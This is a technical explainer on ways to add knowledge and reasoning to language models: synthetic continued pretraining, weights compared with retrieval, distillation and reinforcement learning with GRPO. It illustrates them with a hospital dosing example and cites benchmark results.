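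Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the QuALITY questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, so the gain from training was about 80% as large as the gain from retrieval. Combining the two gave 62.6%. When the model trained on plain rephrasings instead, accuracy rose much more slowly with the amount of text.

Yang and colleagues explain the shape of the improvement with a simplified model in which knowledge is a network of related items. The source states some of the relations directly, and others can be deduced by following a chain of stated ones. Each round of rewriting picks two items at random and, if a chain connects them, writes out the relations along it. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is then approximately:

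$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k\mu_k(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the source states, and $C$ is the further share that rewriting can eventually add. The formula groups those further relations by how easy they are to find. $\mu_k$ is the share in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that a given round reveals a particular relation in that group. The easy relations appear early and the hard ones much later, so accuracy rises quickly at first, then slows and levels off at $p+C$. Rewriting cannot supply a dose for newborn babies, for example, if the guideline neither states nor implies one.

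In **Active Reading**, a method from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes study strategies suited to a document, such as building a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then applies each of them. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure facts found in Wikipedia. Training on the articles themselves raised accuracy from 7% to 16%. Accuracy reached 26% with paraphrases, 48% with synthetic questions and answers, and 66% with Active Reading.

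The synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading text did, so coverage does not explain the difference. The Active Reading text had more varied wording, which the researchers think helped the model learn.

Adding more documents made it harder for the model to recall facts from the original ones. Lin and colleagues overcame this with larger weight updates and much more general text. They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, half of them general text. That is as much text as many models are trained on in all of pretraining. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

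**SEAL** (Zweiger and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to improve the rewrites. The model writes five sets of implications for each passage. The researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set, quiz the copies about the passage, and then train the original model to write more sets like the best one. After two rounds with 50 passages each, training on a new passage and the model's own implications gave 47.0% accuracy on SQuAD, slightly better than using implications from the much larger GPT-4.1. Training on 200 passages at once gave 43.8%. The method requires ready-made questions about the training passages, and testing each set takes 30 to 45 seconds.

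**SPA** (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these more elaborate procedures with seven fixed prompts, each repeated many times. In response, a model explains the key concepts of a text, draws a mind map, infers consequences, writes probing questions and answers, invents a case study, stages a discussion between two readers, and explains the text as a teacher would.

Using more rewrites raised accuracy substantially. On the 200 SQuAD passages, going from 5 rewrites per passage to 27 raised it from 58.2% to 70.74%. The lower figure is well above the 43.8% that SEAL originally reported with five rewrites, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways. With up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, SPA reached 91.27%, almost the same as the 91.38% that the original model scored when it could read the passages.

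The table shows the results of Tang and colleagues' comparison at the largest amount of text, 120 million tokens for SQuAD and 455 million for QuALITY.

| Method | How it varies the text | SQuAD (%) | QuALITY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.31 | 39.27 |
| Rephrasing | Rewords the passage | 86.86 | – |
| Questions and answers | Writes questions about the passage | 89.63 | 52.33 |
| SEAL | Learns which implications teach best | 74.23 | – |
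| EntiGraph | Relates pairs and groups of three items | – | 56.22 |
| Active Reading | Invents strategies for each document | 90.25 | 51.75 |
| SPA | Repeats seven fixed prompts | 91.27 | 57.03 |

SEAL did best when there was little text and fell behind as the amount grew. Its rewrites had become repetitive, so file compression shrank them to about a nineteenth of their size, compared with about a quarter for SPA's. Reinforcement learning had rewarded text that helped most in a small sample, which did not reliably predict what would help in a large one.

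The differences among the other methods are small. Even plain rephrasing reached 87% on SQuAD, whose passages are short, so much of the gain there came from the amount of text. The EntiGraph score on QuALITY comes from the original experiment, which used a different model to write the text. SPA also beat EntiGraph and Active Reading by 1 to 4 percentage points on questions that combine several news articles. Choosing the best prompts for SQuAD raised the score on that test by half a point but lowered it on QuALITY by three-quarters of a point, so developers without a specific test in mind may as well use all seven prompts.

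### Mixing questions with documents

All these methods had struggled to match retrieval on long documents. Han, Kim and colleagues investigated why in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (March 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million synthetic tokens about the QuALITY documents, using four recipes: rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and questions with explained answers. Gains from all four levelled off, and even the best remained 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms.

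The 8-billion-parameter model learned more per token from questions than from documents when it wrote the text itself. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because their answers had no explanations. When Han and colleagues removed the explanations, accuracy was poor.

Using a stronger model, with 70 billion parameters, to write the text raised accuracy by an average of 4.5% for the three kinds of document, but by only 0.1% for the questions. Combining the kinds of document made little difference.

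The researchers suspected that documents mainly teach facts, while questions also teach the model how to recall them, so they mixed questions and Active Reading documents in equal amounts. Accuracy kept rising with the amount of text and reached 67.0% at 700 million tokens, compared with 65.3% for retrieval.

To test their explanation, they combined documents about the QuALITY texts with questions about an unrelated set of medical records. This model learned more efficiently than one trained on the documents alone, even though the questions contained none of the tested facts. Questions about the QuALITY texts worked better still, so the model must have learned some facts from them as well. These results fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models store many facts they cannot readily recall.

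The researchers then made the documents more varied with a technique they call Focal Rewriting. Each time the writing model rewrote a document, they gave it a different question to focus on. This raised accuracy to 68.2%, which is 4.4% above retrieval in relative terms.

They then tried the final recipe on a second model, Qwen3 8B, and on two more tests, LongHealth (long medical records) and FinanceBench (company filings). The table gives accuracy in percent.

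| Test | Model | Training only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six settings, and its average relative gain over retrieval across all six was 2.6%. Combining them worked best in every setting, with an average relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

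Where training beats retrieval, the margin is usually small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so a gap of three percentage points there is about five questions. The comparison also favours training because the trained models had practised answering questions about documents, while the models that used retrieval had received no extra training. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better question answering rather than from facts stored in the weights. Combining training with retrieval gives a larger and more consistent gain.

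### A token budget

Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models of four sizes to see how much text each would need to match retrieval. The 265 QuALITY documents average about 6,000 tokens each, or roughly 1.6 million in total. The 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times that total, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model about 813 times.

A rough formula converts these budgets into computation. If a model with $M$ parameters writes $D$ tokens and a model with $N$ parameters trains on them, the number of arithmetic operations is about:

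$$C\approx 2MD+6ND$$

The first term is the computation needed to write the text, and the second is that needed to train on it. The table shows the formula's results when a 70-billion-parameter model writes the text, in units of a billion billion operations.

| Model being trained | Multiple of the source | Synthetic tokens | Writing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 102 | 162 million | 23 | 14 | 36 |
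| 8 billion | 142 | 226 million | 32 | 11 | 42 |
| 4 billion | 177 | 281 million | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.29 billion | 181 | 13 | 194 |

The smallest model is the most expensive to teach. It costs more than five times as much as the largest because the writer has to produce much more text for it. A developer who wants a small model to save money on each answer should also count this cost.

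The researchers extrapolated these budgets from the trend they saw when training the four models on at most 88 million tokens each. For the smallest model, the extrapolation is fifteenfold. The trend could flatten before reaching these budgets, as it did for earlier recipes.

The amounts are still small compared with pretraining. Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. They assume the chip runs at peak speed without interruption, so a real run would take longer. The method needs little compute, but it is still an inefficient way to learn. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) still lists the difficulty of learning from small specialised collections among the basic limits of current models.

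### Choosing between weights and retrieval

Accuracy is only one consideration when a developer decides where to keep facts. Cost, updating, citation and privacy often matter more.

**Compute.** Training takes a lot of compute at the start, while retrieval adds a smaller amount to every question. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval needs a searchable index, time to search it, and a longer prompt. If a system retrieves eight 500-token passages for each question, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 64 trillion operations to read those 4,000 tokens. At that rate, retrieval would use as much compute as the training budget in the table after about 660,000 questions, if the documents stayed the same. A hospital ward will never ask that many questions, though a national health service might.

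**Updating.** With retrieval, the hospital replaces the old guideline in the index, and the next answer can use the new one. With training, the hospital has to generate new text and train the model again. At the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio, one revised guideline of 6,000 tokens would need about 850,000 tokens of rewrites, and the model might still sometimes give the old dose. Later updates can also erase earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues taught a model one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

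**Citation.** A retrieval system can display the passage it used, so a nurse can check a dose against the guideline and may notice if the model misread it. A model that answers from its weights has no passage to display, and if asked for a source, it may invent a plausible reference.

**Privacy.** Retrieval software can check whether a user has permission to read a document before fetching it, and the hospital can delete a patient's record from the index. Once a record is in the weights, anyone who can use the model might be able to extract it, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain from a version that was not trained on it. Both methods can expose documents to an outside company if its model does the rewriting or reads the retrieved passages. The hospital can avoid this by running the models on its own computers.

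Retrieval is the better choice for facts that change, that users need to verify, or that only some people are allowed to see. It also seems safer for exact figures. On FinanceBench as a whole, Lin and colleagues' best trained model scored 27%, while the untrained model scored 44% when given the right document. FinanceBench was also the only test on which one of Han and colleagues' trained models scored lower than retrieval.

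Training makes more sense than retrieval for a large body of knowledge that changes slowly and is in constant demand, especially if answers depend on connections between many documents. It also suits devices that must work without access to an index. Where accuracy justifies the expense, developers can use both. For example, a hospital could train a model on its pharmacology textbooks and still have it retrieve the current guideline whenever a nurse asks for a dose.

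## Learning from worked solutions and stronger models

A model that has the right guideline can still make an arithmetic error and tell the nurse to give 75 ml. Examples of how to work out a dose might fix that, but more documents about the syrup will not. SFT on worked solutions trains a model to reproduce every step as well as the answer: 12 kg times 15 mg per kg is 180 mg, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the child needs 7.5 ml.

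Experts can write these solutions, but detailed ones are expensive. Developers often have a stronger model write them instead, and discard those with wrong final answers when the answers can be checked. Training a student model on a fixed collection of a teacher model's answers like this is the simplest form of distillation. Training the student to match the teacher's token probabilities conveys more information, because the probabilities also cover other tokens the teacher might have written.

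Adding more prewritten answers to the training data brings diminishing returns. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, and the trained model reached 60% on AIME 2024. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the lab estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

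### What one early mistake does

Suppose the student writes that 12 × 15 is 1,800. The teacher never makes this mistake, so none of its solutions show how to recover from it, and the student carries on to 75 ml. Mistakes like this are more likely in long solutions. If a student makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, only 37% of its 100-step solutions will be free of mistakes. If it could catch and correct half of its mistakes, 61% of those solutions would be correct.

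On-policy distillation gives the student practice at this. The student writes the solution, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Agarwal and colleagues (2024). A common form of the loss is:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

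$y_{<t}$ is the student's text before token $t$. The loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, measured on the student's own text. The logarithm for each token is its penalty, and a negative penalty is a reward. The table uses invented probabilities for the nurse's question.

| Student's text so far | Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
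| 12 × 15 = | 1,800 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 6.0 |
| 12 × 15 = 1,800 mg. | Wait | 0.01 | 0.30 | −3.4 |
| 12 × 15 = 1,800 mg. 1,800 ÷ 24 = | 75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The teacher penalises the wrong product heavily but not the wrong final answer, because 75 follows correctly from 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab shows a real example, in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to this mistake but not the final answer.

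The row for "Wait" trains the student to recover from a mistake, and it can arise only in a text that already contains one. This student would write "Wait" there in only one attempt in a hundred, so scoring only the tokens it writes would rarely teach it to recover. Developers can instead compare the two models' probabilities for more tokens at each point. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, the training loss covers the student's 16 most likely tokens.

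Training that scores every token takes much less compute than reinforcement learning that gives one score to a whole solution. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, who applied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation to a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation, which scores every token, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

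### Eliciting or extending

If the student never writes "180", scoring its own tokens can show that 1,800 is wrong but not what the right number is. SFT on the teacher's solutions can supply the right number because the solutions contain it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore describes SFT as the stage that makes new tokens possible, and on-policy distillation as choosing among tokens the student can already produce. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance on a student's own attempts can also help it reach solutions that are otherwise hard to reach.

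The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The formula above uses reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's, so the loss is large whenever the teacher assigns high probability to a token that the student hardly ever writes. Developers usually pair reverse KL with the student's text and forward KL with the teacher's, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the divergence and the text can be chosen separately. For example, forward KL on the student's own text could raise the probability of "180" even if the student never wrote it.

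Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether distillation extends a model's reasoning capacity. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek-AI had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the original's at every number of attempts tested, whereas models trained with RLVR lost their lead over their base models as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that distillation had introduced new reasoning patterns, but this finding is based on one pair of models.

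In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate new reasoning patterns from new knowledge. They compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same base model with two distilled models. DeepSeek-AI had trained one on 800,000 answers from R1. The researchers trained the other on a different teacher's correct solutions, using only problems that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Those solutions could show the model better ways to reason but should have taught it little new mathematics.

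With 256 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-AI's model solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 and the base model solved 56.7%, a difference of four problems out of 30. Doubling the base model's attempts did not improve its result. The researchers' own model was more accurate than the base model on single attempts (68% against 60% on MATH-500), but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. The researchers' model failed every attempt at seven of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model solved only one to four times in 256.

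Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends a model's abilities only when it introduces new knowledge. The results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek-AI's model also trained on more than 26 times as many answers, which came from a different teacher. The experiment is stronger evidence that distillation does not always extend a model's abilities.

### A thousand examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), both from early 2025, found that very few worked solutions can be enough to elicit mathematical reasoning. Both projects fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained.

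| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| Problems considered | Tens of millions | 59,029 |
| Source of solutions | Human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and other models | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 16.5 → 57.1 | 26.7 → 50.0 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 79.4 → 94.8 | 84.0 → 92.6 |

The two papers give different starting scores for the same model, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between their final scores means little. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised its AIME score to 56.7% without more training by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

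These gains depend heavily on what the model learned earlier. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining in mathematics and code. They argue that the examples show a model how to use knowledge it already has.

The choice of examples also matters. Both teams discarded problems that existing models could easily solve. In a separate experiment with sets of 500 problems, Ye and colleagues found that training on past AIME problems instead of easy ones raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points. With the same problems, replacing terse solutions with well-organised ones that included checks of their steps raised the score by about 15 points.

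The solutions did not all have to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of s1's solutions as correct, and they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. That may work for mathematics, where the model can often check a result, but a worked medical example with a wrong dose could teach the model that dose.

Later work has weakened the case for careful selection. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared 1,000 random examples with about 1,000 chosen for their similarity to the hard test questions. Even with this access to the test, the chosen set raised accuracy on those questions only from 28.4% to 33.6%. Doubling the size of the set gave a larger gain of 7 points. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the advantage of LIMO's examples over a lower-quality set shrank as the models being trained became more capable.

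More training data can also improve a model's performance. Muennighoff and colleagues saw no substantial gain from training on all 59,000 of their examples, but they note that DeepSeek-AI's distilled model, which is the same size as theirs and was trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024.

A small training set may also leave weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models recover when their reasoning has gone off track, and the LIMO model did worst despite decent scores when working alone. In further experiments, small datasets did not always harm recovery, but the results varied greatly between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

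### When copying fails

Gudibande and colleagues examined early attempts to copy commercial chatbots in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They found, as Thinking Machines Lab summarises it, that a student model can pick up its teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. For example, training on a confident answer about an obscure drug may teach the student to sound confident without teaching it the pharmacology. LIMO and s1 avoided much of this problem by choosing a field in which the student already had most of the knowledge and the solutions spelled out the reasoning.

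Chu and colleagues made a broader criticism of SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). According to Qu's summary, they found that on controlled tasks SFT tended to memorise training examples, while reinforcement learning handled new cases better. They still found SFT useful for teaching a model the form of an answer before reinforcement learning.

Ye and colleagues reply that their model did generalise. Its training set contained no problems in Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese high-school mathematics competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. But they did not repeat Chu and colleagues' tasks, and in one of their own comparisons, SFT on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions lowered the same starting model's average score across ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%.

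Whether SFT generalises seems to depend partly on where the solutions come from. Kim and colleagues trained a small base model on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy by 10.7 points on the training problems but only 0.8 on new ones. When they instead trained the base model on solutions from a copy trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy on new problems rose by 11.6 points, almost matching the copy's. Both runs used SFT, so the training method alone cannot explain why only one generalised. Training on a model's own solutions can still work, as Liu and colleagues' gains with Llama show.

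In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a model distilled on a few examples outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. The paper suggests that the distilled model did better because it more often tried several approaches and monitored its own reasoning.

According to Qu, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that checkpoints with higher SFT scores could end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that SFT can make the model's attempts more alike, leaving fewer alternatives to try during reinforcement learning. Pass@k with many attempts and loss on held-out examples predicted the final result much better than SFT scores did. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning can therefore save several checkpoints and choose among them by these measures.

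In on-policy distillation, a stronger model is not always a better teacher. If the student's attempts look nothing like the teacher's own work, the teacher's next-token probabilities may be a poor guide to continuing them. Thinking Machines Lab needed much larger batches of attempts when the student could not already produce the kind of solution its teacher preferred. SFT on the teacher's answers before on-policy training can bring the student closer to the teacher.

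### A model as its own teacher

One way to get a teacher that is close to the student is to use the same model with extra information. A hospital could give one copy of a model the dosing guideline and have another answer the nurse's question without it, then train the second copy to match the first. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

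The extra information $c$, here the guideline, appears only on the teacher's side. The student has to move what $c$ contributes into its weights.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's example answer as the extra information and asked it to respond in its own way. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the example. The example gave away the answer, so the perfect score means little by itself, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's behaviour was also closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than that of a model fine-tuned on the examples (1.26).

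They also tested whether the method could add facts, using articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the model to use the new facts but didn't name the event.

| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
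|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

Continued pretraining was a weak baseline here because it used the articles without the many rewrites that synthetic continued pretraining adds. Even so, the student went from knowing none of these facts to answering almost as well as a model that could read the article, so self-distillation can add knowledge to a model. In theory, the method should use reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best, perhaps because it can raise the probability of names and places the student would never have written. On the skills they tested, self-distillation also improved pass@k for k up to 128.

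Self-distillation is especially useful when the examples contain answers but no reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical questions with short answers. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, because the model was learning to imitate the short answers. With self-distillation, the teacher still reasoned at length, and the student's accuracy rose to 43.7%.

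Self-distillation works only if the model can make good use of the extra information. On a chemistry test, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat SFT by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. It worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Student models also sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss made this less common. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

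### Where the competence comes from

All these methods need a person, document or model that already has the competence. The source need not be perfect. Nearly half of the solutions s1 was trained on were wrong, yet it scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, just below the 60.0% scored by the Gemini model that wrote them.

Copying a good strategy is much easier than finding one. Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to improve a base model's mathematics, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 training steps, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. But distillation worked only because reinforcement learning had already produced a model to copy. It could not teach a model the right dose of a new drug for a premature baby if no doctor, guideline or other model could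 supply it.

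## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only problems whose answers a program can check, not worked solutions. It therefore suits mathematics, programming and parts of other fields. In medicine, for example, a program can check a dose in millilitres but not a letter explaining the treatment to a worried parent.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR extends a model's reasoning or just elicits what the model could already do.

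### One group of eight attempts

Most open research on RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of solutions to one problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates each solution's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's average.
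4. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in a solution with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a solution with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new solutions to other problems, and the process repeats.

The advantage of solution $i$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

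$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose a model answers the nurse's question eight times and gives the right dose, 7.5 ml, twice. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\times 6}/8$, or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
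|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare correct solution therefore gets a large advantage. But if all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. In these cases the standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

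Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a wrong solution correctly multiplies 12 by 15 and then misplaces a decimal point, training makes the multiplication slightly less likely too. Over many groups this should mostly even out, because correct multiplications appear more often in solutions that end correctly.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of solutions can move the model. Write $\rho_t$ for a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. Training maximises the average over all tokens of:

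$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token originally had a probability of 0.10. Training gains nothing further by raising that probability above 0.12 in a correct solution or lowering it below 0.08 in a wrong one. PPO has the same limit, but it trains a second network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

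### When the base model catches up

To test whether RLVR extends reasoning, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained version.

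The table shows results over the course of one GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. It gives the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
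| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem on its first attempt (pass@1), but it could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts (pass@256). Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 percentage points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

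Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's, did not close the gap at large numbers of attempts, so a loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

A model with 256 attempts may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, since code has to pass every test. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

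Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) disagree with this interpretation and argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning. But their evidence depends on judge models to check the reasoning, and Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges often miss errors.

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with the training of Go programs, which started with random play and discovered strategies no human had taught them. A language model has far more possible outputs than Go has possible games, so random exploration would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards possible by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it has already learned.

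### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a solution reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

The researchers then ran the base model and the trained model side by side. They used the trained model's choice whenever the two models ranked different tokens first, and otherwise let the base model continue. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

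The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain, much as other openings did in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. In the successful solutions the researchers examined, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, while others began a check. In one solution, the base model had just added 404 and 405, and the borrowed word "Wait" led it to check for double counting.

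When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often did, its accuracy fell to 4.48%. The trained model had learned when a check was useful, which the fixed rule did not capture.

These results suggest that the base model already has much of what it needs. But 4% of a typical 6,200-token solution is about 250 tokens, and each one changes the context for everything that follows. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's solutions, so a small share of tokens can still greatly change the reasoning.

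At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.64% and the trained model 61.40%, a near tie that Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.50%. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. Choosing at random between whole solutions from the two models gave only 61.45%, so having two models does not by itself explain the result. The loss of variety therefore seems to be a side effect that developers might avoid. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that their experiment does not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not reach.

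In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of elicitation. They collected 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

### Learning to combine skills

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. *ProRL* (2025) argues that this happens if training continues long enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point out that *ProRL*'s gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base models had significant limitations. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers much better.

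Longer training also helped in an experiment by Du and colleagues. A run had apparently stopped improving, but another 2,000 steps raised the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. They measured single attempts, so the gain could still come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task to make sure the model had not seen the answers in pretraining. Each problem gives a string of characters and a function that changes it, and the model has to predict the result. They first taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another.

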